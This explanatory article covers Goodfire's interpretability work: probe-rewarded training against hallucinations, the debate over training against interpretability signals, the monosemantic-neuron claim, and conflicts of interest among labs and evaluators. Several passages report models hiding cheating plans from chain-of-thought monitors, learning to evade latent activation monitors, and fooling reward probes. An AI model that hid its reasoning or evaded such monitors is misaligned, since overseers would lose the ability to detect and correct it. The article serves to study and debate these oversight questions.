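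Goodfire's first full experiment was simpler and didn't split up gradients at all. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that models make up, in Google's open-weight Gemma 3 12B. They used four probes:

1. The first marks each factual claim in an answer.
2. The second estimates the probability that the claim is made up. If this is high, the model gets the claim back in a separate exchange and chooses to keep it, retract it or correct it.
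3. The third scores retractions.
4. The fourth scores corrections.

Reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely, then trains the model on the last two scores. The full reward is

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

with the original Gemma judging the first two by reading the text. Multiplying them means that a response can't earn much by pleasing the probe with gibberish.

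The probes were trained on labels from Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked claims with web searches. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini directly for the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for the probes. The probes also did better than Gemma's grading of its own responses. When each method picked from 256 attempts at handling a hallucination, the probes' picks succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations therefore contain information about its errors that its self-grading doesn't reliably reveal.

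### Why the probe reads a frozen copy

Training directly against a probe is easy to get wrong. The toy layer's "contract" probe (multipliers 0.5, −0.5 and 1, threshold 0.5) gives the French contract, at (1.8, 1.6, 0.8), a score of 0.9. If training penalises that score and the gradient passes through the probe, the gradient favours the smallest shift in the activations that lowers the score. Moving them to (1.65, 1.75, 0.5) brings the score down to 0.45, which is below the threshold, so the probe misses the contract. Later layers can adjust to the shift, so the model may go on writing contracts as before.

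Prasad and colleagues closed this route in two ways. They ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, which read the text written by the model in training, so the model could not raise its score by changing its activations unless its text changed too. The model also received only a score for each response, with no gradient through the probe to show how to raise it. It could still have learned to write false corrections that the probes rated as correct. But McGrath argues in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* that such text would also have had to fool Gemini with web search, which graded the results.

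| Set-up | Fall in hallucinations compared with the original Gemma |
|---|---|
| Trained model on its own | 10% |
| Trained model, corrections kept separate from the answer | 31% |
| Original model, corrections inserted into the answer | Comparable to the row above |
| Trained model, corrections inserted, best of 32 attempts chosen | 58% |

Most of the 58% reduction in hallucinations depends on probes running while the model answers. Inserting corrections accounts for 35 of the 58 points, because an early correction reduces later errors in the same answer. Goodfire told investors and the public that it had halved hallucinations "using interpretability-informed training", which overstates the training's contribution.

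The system also leaves many errors in place. Of every 100 hallucinations, the probes detect 56. The model corrects about 12 of those, properly retracts 20 and mishandles the other 24.

Training seems to have done little damage to the model's other abilities. The trained model scored within a point of the original on nine of ten standard benchmarks and two points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. However, the original Gemma scored only 23.3 on the mathematics benchmark in Goodfire's set-up, against a published 83.8, so these tests may have missed some loss of ability. The trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it didn't become evasive.

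### "The Most Forbidden Technique"

In the LessWrong post *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (6 February 2026), Satya Benson called Goodfire's plan an instance of "The Most Forbidden Technique", the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's name for training against the signals people use to detect bad behaviour. Benson worried that training pressure on any interpretability technique eventually makes it useless, but asked whether choosing among parts of a gradient might be different.

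OpenAI has shown how this can happen with written reasoning. It penalised models whose chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat. Cheating fell at first, but with longer training it came back, and the models no longer wrote down their plans.

The loss would be serious for anyone who wants to use interpretability as a test set, an independent check that the model has never been trained against. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this use in an essay that McGrath discusses. A commenter on a later LessWrong post explained why internals are the last check available. A developer who trains on a model's behaviour can still check its reasoning, and one who trains on its reasoning can still check its internals. After training on the internals, good readings could mean either that the problem is gone or that the model has learned to hide it.

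LessWrong user themanxloiner asked in *themanxloiner's shortform* whether Goodfire's funding round was a big deal for the field. One critic replied that it was mildly big, mostly because a lab's "whole value proposition" was now to measure misalignment with interpretability and train against the measurement. The critic expected this to make interpretability harder overall.

McGrath conceded in the thread that he would endorse the technique in a risky situation, such as a frontier training run, only with a strong solution to the test-set problem. In the March interview, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, said he wouldn't currently use it to make a model less deceptive, and that it might never be suitable for that.

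Goodfire's proposed solution is to use different tools for training and testing. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as SAEs and parameter decomposition. A developer tests a finished model only once before release, so it can use slower methods, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. McGrath admits that this is hypothetical and that the tools may rest on the same assumptions. If they all depend on superposition, for example, a model could evade them all in the same way.

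Neel Nanda, the creator of TransformerLens, who now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, defended the research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He argued that all training optimises some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and that nobody has shown that using internals is uniquely dangerous. He also doubted that interpretability was yet good enough to serve as a test set, since he knew of no lie detector he trusted. He was more worried about repeatedly retraining the probe during training, which might teach a model to produce activations that no probe can read. Nanda had commented on McGrath's essay before publication. His own team also works on the subject, so he has his own reasons to defend it.

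The critics are right about who should bear the burden of proof. One commenter predicted that labs would adopt any useful technique unless someone had already shown that it hides bad behaviour. Nanda replied that such a test would be easy to run and that he would probably give it to a MATS scholar. But testing a method is much less useful after labs have adopted it than before.

### Did the probes still work?

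In one check on the trained Gemma, Prasad and colleagues used the reward probes to choose among 32 attempts, once with activations from the frozen copy and once with activations from the trained model. The success rates were almost the same, so a company could run the system without keeping a second model in memory. This check used only one training run.

They also ran the detection probes on the trained model's own activations. When the system inserted corrections into the answer, 85% of the claims it flagged were hallucinations, and it caught 56% of all hallucinations. The detection probe's earlier AUROC of 0.94 was measured on the original model with the claims already marked, so we can't tell from these figures whether training weakened the probe.

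This evidence is encouraging for the frozen-copy method but has little bearing on deception. Training rewarded the model for handling errors well and never penalised it for setting off the detection probes, so it had no direct incentive to hide hallucinations from them. It did have an incentive to fool the reward probes, but only for 360 steps and on a task where doing the right thing was fairly easy. McGrath said that when the researchers trained for longer, the model became incoherent before it learned to fool the probe. Goodfire's proposal for separate tools depends on activation oracles or other independent tools still working, but nobody checked whether they did.

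Other work from 2026 suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the training set-up. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, published a comparison of set-ups a few days after Goodfire's paper. According to McGrath, passing gradients through the probe failed immediately, and accurate probes put more pressure on a model to actually change its behaviour. Balsam acknowledged that FAR.AI had found several set-ups in which models learned to hide.

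*LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (September 2026) is less reassuring. The researchers showed models a monitor's earlier verdicts to see whether they would alter their activations to avoid being caught. Ordinary models shifted their activations along the monitored direction, but not far enough to escape. Multiplying the shift by eight was enough. A model trained to evade monitors also evaded ones that weren't used in its training, and lost little ability. Goodfire's experiment didn't train for evasion, so these results don't predict what its method would do. They do suggest that models can learn evasion as a general skill, in which case testing with a different monitor may not be enough.

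### What customers want to buy

Customers can see the benefit when training makes a chatbot produce fewer mistakes, but an inspection that finds no problems doesn't change the product. Goodfire's business reflects this. According to the March interview, its contracts start in the seven figures, and its customers either have their own models or want to adapt open ones. McGrath makes a similar argument about research. He finds most interpretability benchmarks unconvincing and thinks training a better model gives researchers a direct measure of whether their tools work.

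Goodfire's choice of topic doesn't need a commercial explanation, though, since Nanda's team, FAR.AI and researchers on Anthropic's fellowship programme have all studied the use of model internals in training. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier methods that take rewards from a model's hidden states, including SWIFT, which uses these rewards to choose among several answers. Balsam also said that Goodfire's work on customers' models still relied mostly on conventional training. On LessWrong, McGrath said that intentional design was one of several directions and not crucial to profitability, but his critic had heard the opposite from people who had worked with the company.

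Selling to frontier labs raises the most safety concern and has the weakest commercial case. McGrath called the labs "terrible customers" because there are so few of them and each would want exclusive rights. They could also learn the technique and stop needing Goodfire. Nanda doubted that a lab would pay more than about $25 million for such research, and thought companies adapting open models were a better market. McGrath still did not rule out selling to labs, since Goodfire might want to offer them monitoring tools or, one day, a training method it considered safe. Nanda thought a lab was more likely to get the technology by buying the company.

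Commercial interests have had a clearer effect on what Goodfire publishes. It described the hallucination method in detail, but McGrath and Balsam said they were holding back other intentional design work. McGrath gave commercial reasons and a safety reason, that Goodfire couldn't take back a published technique if it turned out to be dangerous. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered. The LessWrong critic also said that Goodfire had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, some of them secret. McGrath replied that the default paperwork no longer included them, declined to discuss the details, and accepted that people would trust him somewhat less as a result.

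Balsam argues that Goodfire has its own reason to be careful, because it sells monitors and would lose that business if its training made models unreadable. This gives the company a good reason to protect probes for hallucinations or cheating, which customers use every day, but much less reason to protect the slower tools an auditor would need to look for deception, because few of its customers are likely to pay for such audits.

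## Goodfire's claim that most neurons have one main meaning

On 15 October 2026, Goodfire published "Neural Networks are Already Clean", an essay by Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who used to work at OpenAI. He claimed that most neurons in modern language models have one main meaning, and that researchers had misread the classic evidence to the contrary. SAEs and parameter decomposition, two of the tools Goodfire wants to use in training, replace a network's neurons with units that are supposed to be easier to understand. The essay suggested that this step may often be unnecessary.

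### The belief under attack

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, and Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives the reason a network might need it. If each neuron stood for one concept, a network of 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts, and in practice far fewer, because understanding dogs alone takes several. If networks overlap their concepts, reading neurons one at a time is a poor way to understand them. This is largely why researchers put so much work into SAEs.

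Some prominent researchers doubted that anyone would ever fully interpret a neural network. Chris Olah of Anthropic has said that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", according to the policy writer Dean Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said in October 2024 that he expected researchers to find useful clues but never a full interpretation, as Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad* reports.

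Cammarata had helped spread the pessimism. He co-wrote "Zoom In", a 2020 paper on the circuits of image models, and in 2023 he launched OpenAI's project to describe neurons automatically. The project could label only a small fraction of neurons, which strengthened the belief that networks mix unrelated ideas, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

He now gives five reasons a neuron might look polysemantic. The researcher's tools may be too crude, or the explanation built on them may be bad. The network may have learned poorly. The neuron's meaning may have branched out in related directions, or the network may really have packed unrelated things into one neuron because they rarely occur together, which is superposition. Cammarata thinks superposition explains so little that researchers can ignore it.

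### Foxes, cars and pool tables

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. It fires for cat and fox faces and for the fronts of cars, and for years researchers used it as an example of a neuron that arbitrarily mixes unrelated concepts. Cammarata writes that he had seen its grid of images hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds wondering what single thing it might detect. He decided that it detects pointed, V-shaped outlines.

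The new label fits pictures that the old one didn't explain. According to the Hindustan Times, the neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK adds that it responds to V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes move its activity in the opposite direction. It's less clear whether the label fits cat legs, which the original description also listed, because they aren't an obvious V. Cammarata also reports more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect one pose across cars, dogs and other objects, so the V-shape neuron doesn't seem to be an exception.

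He calls the main cause of the remaining confusion recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron picks up new uses related to its existing ones, and these lead to further uses. One language-model neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training would struggle to connect the first use with the last.

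Another neuron, in a frontier language model, fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses containing Base64, a code that writes data as ordinary characters. Base64 turns the letters "pro" into "cHJv", so a reader wouldn't see the link. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words. Translating the Bengali also led back to "pr".

These examples are persuasive, but people are good at finding a common thread after the fact. Ball imagines a neuron that fires on red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, which seem unrelated until someone notices that Italy produces them all. He uses the example to support Cammarata, but it also shows how easily an explanation can stretch, because Italy produces many things. A fair test would be whether the neuron fires on untested Italian products and not on products from other countries.

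Researchers could also test recursive generalisation by tracking neurons across the 154 training checkpoints of EleutherAI's Pythia models. If the idea is right, a neuron should gain its uses one after another, each close to one it already has, whereas superposition allows an unrelated use to appear at any time.

### Counting neurons

The essay's most quoted figures come from two language models. The 2023 figure is from Cammarata's earlier project at OpenAI.

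| Model | What the researchers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | 1.7% interpreted |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Random sample of 500 neurons | About 70% have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron "poles", in a preliminary audit | About 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood |

The GPT-2 sample of 500 random neurons is large enough that chance alone would usually move a 70% estimate by no more than about four points. The larger uncertainty is in what counts as one main meaning.

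A "pole" appears to be one side of a neuron. In models such as Qwen and Llama, the positive and negative sides can respond to different things, which is why Transluce described them separately. Counting by pole makes the result look slightly better than counting by neuron. If 10% of poles fail, between 80% and 90% of neurons pass on both sides, depending on how often both poles of the same neuron fail. A neuron that passes on both sides may still have a different function on each.

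Cammarata judged the GPT-2 neurons with the help of modern AI tools, which can look through far more examples than a person can. When stuck on a neuron, he asks how he would describe it without using groups of nouns. This rules out an answer like "cats and cars" but allows one like "V-shaped." His standard lets a neuron have small related meanings alongside its main one. If a neuron has two or three meanings, he proposes assuming that they belong together for the network.

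None of the Qwen categories is for neurons with two unrelated functions, which superposition predicts. An auditor would have to label such a neuron "not yet understood" or, after finding some link between the functions, put it in one of the other groups. The 90% figure is therefore weak evidence against superposition, though it's better evidence that most neurons have a recognisable theme.

### Why 1.7% and 70% don't measure the same thing

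OpenAI's 2023 project scored GPT-4's descriptions of neurons by simulation, so a neuron counted as interpreted only if a model could closely predict its activity from the description. The 2026 question was whether a neuron has one main meaning, which can be true even if no one can predict its activity well.

Take a neuron with these invented activations:

| Word | contract | lease | promise | oath | river | green |
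|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 10 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction from the description "the word 'contract'" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between the two rows is 0.59, so this neuron counts as uninterpreted if the pass mark is 0.7. But a person reading the top row sees a neuron for binding commitments and counts it as having one main meaning.

Two things therefore changed between the 1.7% and 70% results. Today's models write better descriptions than GPT-4 did, which would raise the score on the old test too, and the new standard is easier to meet. A researcher could separate these effects by rerunning the 2023 test on the same 500 neurons with a 2026 model writing the descriptions. Comparing 1.7% with 90%, as some enthusiasts did, is worse because it also compares an old model with a new one and neurons with poles. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed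 the reactions on thezvi, warned that this wasn't a like-for-like jump.

### Excitement and caution at the labs

Some of the strongest praise came from OpenAI. Ball, whom Mowshowitz lists as an OpenAI employee, wrote on social media that the day might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought people might remember it as "a major moment in scientific history". Ball was more cautious in his newsletter, where he acknowledged that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about the neurons but wrong about what follows from them.

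Interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. Evžen Wybitul, whom Mowshowitz quotes, joked that half his feed was OpenAI staff from outside the field praising the essay extravagantly, and the other half was interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, who thought it was fine. Gao co-founded EleutherAI and led OpenAI's project to train SAEs on GPT-4, so he knows the subject well but also has a stake in a rival method.

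Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind raised the most substantial objections. According to IBTimes UK, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought the essay defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him.

His other objection would stand even if Cammarata's count were right. Knowing what a neuron mostly does doesn't guarantee knowing everything it does. In an example reported by the Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A language model with about a million neurons has some 500 billion possible pairs, and far more larger groups, so labelling neurons one at a time cannot rule out such combinations. They matter to safety inspectors because a model that hides something is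 unlikely to do so through a neuron mainly used for hiding things.

Part of the essay can serve as an answer to this. Cammarata argues that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding one part of it, because explaining one part limits what neighbouring parts can mean, as in a crossword. He would therefore map the whole network before looking for deception, since deception is probably made of smaller mechanisms that researchers can't guess in advance. He also thinks larger models are easier to interpret, because their neurons have narrower meanings.

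This research plan is reasonable, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A crossword solver can check a printed solution that fills every square, but an auditor doesn't know when the map of a network is complete. Even a remainder of 2–4% would be 20,000 to 40,000 neurons in a model with about a million, not counting the minor uses of neurons the auditor thinks are understood.

Cammarata claims less than some of his admirers do. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis and says the idea that neurons might be most of what interpretability needs is highly speculative. His weaker claim is that a network's own neurons should at least be among the things researchers study, which few of his critics would dispute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, replied with a sceptical parable, though Mowshowitz thought Yudkowsky seemed slightly less worried than before.

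### What other studies have found

Nobody outside Goodfire appears to have repeated either audit by November 2026. Several studies have tested related claims, with mixed results.

Evidence for the fallback position appeared months before the essay. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that they could describe a language model's computations with as few active neurons as SAE features. Transluce's two founders are among the co-authors, so this evidence doesn't depend on Goodfire. It shows that neurons are useful units for tracing a computation, which could be true even if many had several meanings.

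Goodfire's follow-up looks for groups of neurons. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts and recorded which neurons most influenced each prediction. They linked neurons that were influential together more often than expected by chance, and used an algorithm to split the resulting network into "communities". They then tested each community on new prompts. A community passed if removing it changed the prediction a lot, and keeping it while removing nearly all the other neurons in the same layers changed the prediction very little. Removing all the neurons in those layers also had to damage the prediction, because otherwise the second condition would be too easy to meet.

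One community of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the six produced a median divergence of 4.99 from the original prediction (0 means identical). Keeping only those six and four others, out of 86,016 neurons in the six layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053. The four others rank among the most influential neurons on more than a fifth of all prompts. Removing any one of the six does almost no harm because the others compensate.

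The method found thousands of communities, for tasks such as closing brackets, choosing between "is" and "are", and adding numbers. But the communities explained at least one layer's contribution on only 10.3% of new prompts, and at least twelve layers' contributions on 3.3%. Shilov and colleagues say the rest may be unexplained because their search was limited or because some computations don't come down to a few neurons. The result fits Cammarata's picture for grammar and formatting, but leaves open whether that picture holds for most of what the model does. It also suggests that studying neurons one at a time may miss groups that perform a computation together.

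In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), a group led from MIT, asked a more basic question, whether a model's own axes mean anything. They compared 12 language models with each other, with brain scans of people reading the same sentences, and with linguistic properties such as grammatical correctness. They then rotated each model's axes at random. This is like turning the grid on a map, which leaves the distances between places the same but makes each grid line run through different places. If the original axes were arbitrary, the rotation should not affect the comparisons.

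Rotation made a small difference. In the comparisons between models, the average match fell from 0.27 with the original axes to 0.25 after rotation, and it fell in all 12 comparisons. The original axes also matched much less well than the best possible rotation. So individual axes carry some meaning, but much of the information lies in directions that combine several axes. The test used the state that a model passes from layer to layer, whereas Cammarata's neurons sit inside the layers, where the case for readable units is stronger, so it neither confirms nor refutes his audits.

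Two other results point towards features sharing neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested whether a small network can imitate a larger one. It found that a narrow student network copied about 9% of its teacher's neurons outright and seemed to represent another 7% without any matching neuron. This suggests that superposition can occur when a network is short of neurons, which is when the theory predicts it. But the measure is weak, because the student also predicted many of the remaining neurons moderately well.

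Nordfors (2026), in *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, mapped Qwen3.8-27B and reports that the vast majority of its neurons contribute to several patterns. He silenced about 4% of the neurons at a time and found that the model could, for example, lose the idea of a tipping point while still recognising that a text was about politics. Cammarata could reply that a neuron with one job may well contribute to several human-chosen categories. Nordfors released the sets of neurons and the code for his demonstrations but doesn't describe how he built the maps, so his count is as hard to check as Cammarata's.

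*Neurons Are All You Need* (2026) cites the idea as a conjecture while trying to explain why one method of choosing neurons works better than others. In a November survey of the field, Barez and colleagues still describe widespread polysemanticity.

### A company that publishes essays

Cammarata spent many months studying image and language models before he wrote the essay, though its best-known example is a neuron that had been public for years. A lab or a doctoral student could have re-examined that neuron, and InceptionV1 is tiny by current standards. But Goodfire gave one researcher the time, and it published an argument that undercuts the SAEs behind its first product. Lucius Bushnaq, who also works on parameter decomposition, co-wrote the follow-up on neuron communities, so the company is backing several competing accounts of what a network's basic parts are.

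Goodfire also had a commercial reason to favor this claim, because a company that sells tools for reading networks has a larger market if networks are readable. Some of the praise deserves less weight for a similar reason. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire in 2026 about buying it or working with it, and Sam Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work.

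Cammarata published his essay without peer review, which let him set out a broad hypothesis that would have been hard to fit in a conference paper. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) notes that he separated what he had observed from what he proposed and what he was guessing. But he left the details of the language-model experiments to a later companion paper, and the 90% figure was in the news within days, so critics had to argue over it without seeing the scoring behind it. Goodfire handled the neuron communities better, publishing a full paper, code and a website where anyone can look through the groups.

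## Anthropic's investment in Goodfire and OpenAI's talks to buy it

Anthropic bought a small stake in Goodfire in April 2025. In 2026 Anthropic's rival OpenAI discussed buying the whole company, reportedly for more than $5 billion, but they did not reach a deal. Goodfire is instead sending researchers to work inside OpenAI, while Anthropic presumably still holds its shares. Other organisations that study frontier models have written rules to avoid ties like these, and the rules differ a lot.

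### Anthropic's million dollars

Goodfire's announcement of the April 2025 round, as SVDaily published it, doesn't specify how much of the $50 million came from Anthropic or mention a board seat. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, contributed a statement calling mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable. According to the Chinese technology news site IT之家, The Information later reported that Anthropic had invested $1 million, its first direct investment in another start-up.

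Anthropic's $1 million was 2% of the round and about 0.5% of the $207 million Goodfire has raised. Journalists correctly call Goodfire "Anthropic-backed," but the phrase makes the stake sound bigger than it is.

The share of the company that Anthropic got depends on Goodfire's valuation in 2025, which the announcement doesn't include. Venture investors often take around 20% in a round like this. If they did here, Goodfire was worth $250 million including the new money, and Anthropic got 0.4%. In February 2026 Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. If that valuation also includes the new money, the new shares made up 12% of the company and diluted everyone else's:

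0.4% × (1 − 150/1,250) ≈ 0.35%

A 0.35% stake would be worth about $4.4 million at the February valuation and about $17.6 million in a $5 billion sale. If the 2025 investors took a third of the company, Anthropic's share would now be closer to 0.6%.

A shareholder of this size can't choose directors or block a sale on its own. Investment contracts often promise regular financial reports only to shareholders above a minimum size, and Anthropic may fall below it. Even an investor with full information rights normally sees accounts and budgets, not customers' data. Anthropic's stake evidently doesn't worry OpenAI, which has agreed to let Goodfire study its training runs.

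Anthropic could influence Goodfire more through future business than through its investment. In 2025 Goodfire said it would expand its research with frontier model developers, and Anthropic is one of very few. Anthropic controls access to Claude's activations, and it could become a customer or hire Goodfire's staff. A Goodfire researcher who wants to study Claude has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic whether or not it owns shares, so the $1 million probably adds little influence.

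Goodfire's research since then shows no sign of deference to Anthropic. The company has funded parameter decomposition, a rival to the Anthropic team's transcoders, and published Cammarata's case for studying neurons directly. But disagreeing about methods is fairly easy. Publishing a finding that embarrassed Anthropic would be a harder test of Goodfire's independence, and it has had little chance to make one. Its study of cheating agents used open models because its probes need activations that Anthropic doesn't release.

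### What OpenAI reportedly proposed

The talks took place in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI had good reason to talk to an interpretability company. Its investigators had transcripts of what the agents did and wrote, but these can be a poor guide to why a model did something.

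According to IT之家, which relayed the story, unnamed people with knowledge of the talks said that an OpenAI executive had proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making some other commercial deal. Nothing public shows that OpenAI made a formal offer, so the figure could be anything from a worked-out bid to a number that one executive mentioned in a meeting. Another reason for caution is that a leaked price of $5 billion helps Goodfire the next time it raises money.

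According to IT之家, Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on thezvi, that Goodfire turned OpenAI down, and he tells readers to draw their own conclusions about its motives.

A price of more than $5 billion would have been over four times Goodfire's February valuation and at least 200 times what Neel Nanda thought a lab might pay for the training research alone. A buyer of the whole company also gets the staff, and can keep both the staff and the unpublished methods from its competitors.

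Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, so its directors could have refused a good price on the grounds that a sale would harm its public purpose. The reported reason was commercial, though, and that can change with the price. Goodfire's investors will also want to sell their shares eventually. The company's plan to have several developers as customers is hard to reconcile with McGrath's remark that labs make "terrible customers", unless most of those developers are companies adapting open models.

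On the day The Information published its story, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would assess its models. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. Even if it is, Goodfire is now assessing a company that recently discussed buying it and might do so again. If Goodfire reports problems, it risks losing future contracts, as any contractor would, but its shareholders could also lose a buyer willing to pay billions.

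### A purchase that went through

OpenAI did buy another company that tests AI models, Promptfoo, which makes free software that sends test prompts to AI applications and scores the answers. The software can also attack an application to look for weaknesses, such as obeying instructions hidden in a document. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was acquiring Promptfoo and would build the company's technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses that use AI agents. The companies didn't disclose the terms, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*.

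Promptfoo had 23 staff, but more than 350,000 developers had used its software and 130,000 were active each month, according to *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* by its founders, Webster and D'Angelo. They promised to keep the software open source and continue supporting a diverse range of providers and models. This mattered because many developers used Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with competing ones.

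*Who Owns the Trust Layer?*, a newsletter from the software vendor TinyFish, doubted that the promise would last. It argued that developers had trusted Promptfoo because no model company owned it, and noted that nobody had announced a barrier between the open-source project and OpenAI's commercial platform. Promptfoo's attack tests also used GPT-5 as their default grader, so an OpenAI model was grading OpenAI's competitors.

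Eight months later, the founders have largely kept their word. Cankurt's *Promptfoo* lists updates that added GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and one that updated the connection to Anthropic's agent software. Promptfoo still advertises side-by-side comparisons of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and maintains a guide to testing Claude (Promptfoo's *Anthropic*). Outside developers don't seem to have left. TinyFish counted 248 contributors in March and Cankurt 394 in November, though they may have counted differently.

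OpenAI also has a reason to maintain the project. In June OpenAI (2026) announced that it was winding down its testing product, Evals, and recommended that Evals users move to Promptfoo. Supporting rival models is good business for OpenAI, because companies that use models from several developers would have little use for a tool that tested only OpenAI's.

Cankurt still calls the project's future unclear, and eight months isn't long. Adding support for a competitor's model is also an easier promise to keep than publishing a comparison in which OpenAI's models do badly. Developers who worry about the grader can rerun the tests with another company's model as the grader and see whether the ranking changes.

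Promptfoo is a poor guide to what would happen to Goodfire under OpenAI's ownership, because it tests models from the outside. Anyone with an ordinary paid account can use it to test Claude, so Anthropic doesn't need to trust Promptfoo's owner. Goodfire's methods need activations or weights, which Anthropic, Google and other frontier labs would probably not give to a subsidiary of OpenAI, though Goodfire could still study open models. Promptfoo's open-source licence also lets its users copy the code and continue without OpenAI. Goodfire has published its code for parameter decomposition but has withheld much of its work on training, which a buyer would own.

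### Written rules about lab money

Apollo has the most explicit conflict-of-interest rules among the organisations in the earlier sections. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks clients to pay a fair market price, and doesn't accept work if the payment depends on the result. It takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't take part in evaluating it.

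AVERI, the nonprofit that wrote the essay on white-box access with Apollo, refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. It does accept API credits, which let it use a company's models for free, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched AVERI in January 2026 because he thought AI companies shouldn't be left to judge their own safety, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026).

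In this table, the rows for Apollo and AVERI mostly describe written rules, and the rows for Transluce and Goodfire describe what they do.

| Organisation | Equity | Fees | Grants | Credits | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Refuses investment from organisations it evaluates | Market price, whatever the result | Refuses them from organisations it evaluates | Not mentioned in its rules | New projects start at the strictest level of secrecy |
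| AVERI | Nonprofit, no shares to sell | No cash from frontier labs | No cash from frontier labs or their executives | Accepts them from six companies | Its Google test produced a public method but no public score |
| Transluce | Nonprofit, no shares to sell | About 20% of its funding was earned revenue | Appeal for 2026 named no donors | Unclear | Can't publish its results on OpenAI's internal-only models |
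| Goodfire | Anthropic invested in 2025 | Sells to companies that build or adapt models | Unclear | Unclear | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers there, but will publish some findings |

Unlike the other three, Goodfire doesn't appear to have published a policy on independence or conflicts of interest. Under Apollo's rules, it couldn't have taken Anthropic's money if it expected to evaluate Anthropic's models. Goodfire is now assessing one of Anthropic's competitors, a situation Apollo's rules for organisations don't cover.

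Credits give a lab less influence than cash does. An evaluator can't pay salaries with them, and if one company withdrew its credits, AVERI could still test the other companies' models for free and pay for access to that company's. But credits save an evaluator money, and a company might stop giving them after a harsh report.

Even when an evaluator refuses payment, the public may not see the results. In the summer of 2026, AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside an encrypted environment meant to hide AVERI's questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. Brundage said AVERI took no compensation for the work. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and the public account described the method but included no safety score for the model.

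Apollo's default of secrecy has a similar effect. The company decides how much to publish by weighing the benefits against the risks, which is sensible for research on dangerous behaviour. But outsiders can't easily tell whether Apollo has withheld a result for security reasons or because a client preferred it.

Apollo's published rules don't limit how much of its income can come from one lab, so it could charge fair prices and still depend on a single customer. AVERI's ban covers company executives, but MINT Research doesn't mention ordinary employees, and Anthropic's staff may become some of the largest donors in AI safety.

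Juniper Ventures has invested in both Apollo Research and Goodfire, which sell competing monitors for AI agents. If Apollo ever tested Goodfire's monitor, Juniper would have a financial interest in both products. Goodfire's McGrath used to advise Apollo, but Apollo no longer lists him.

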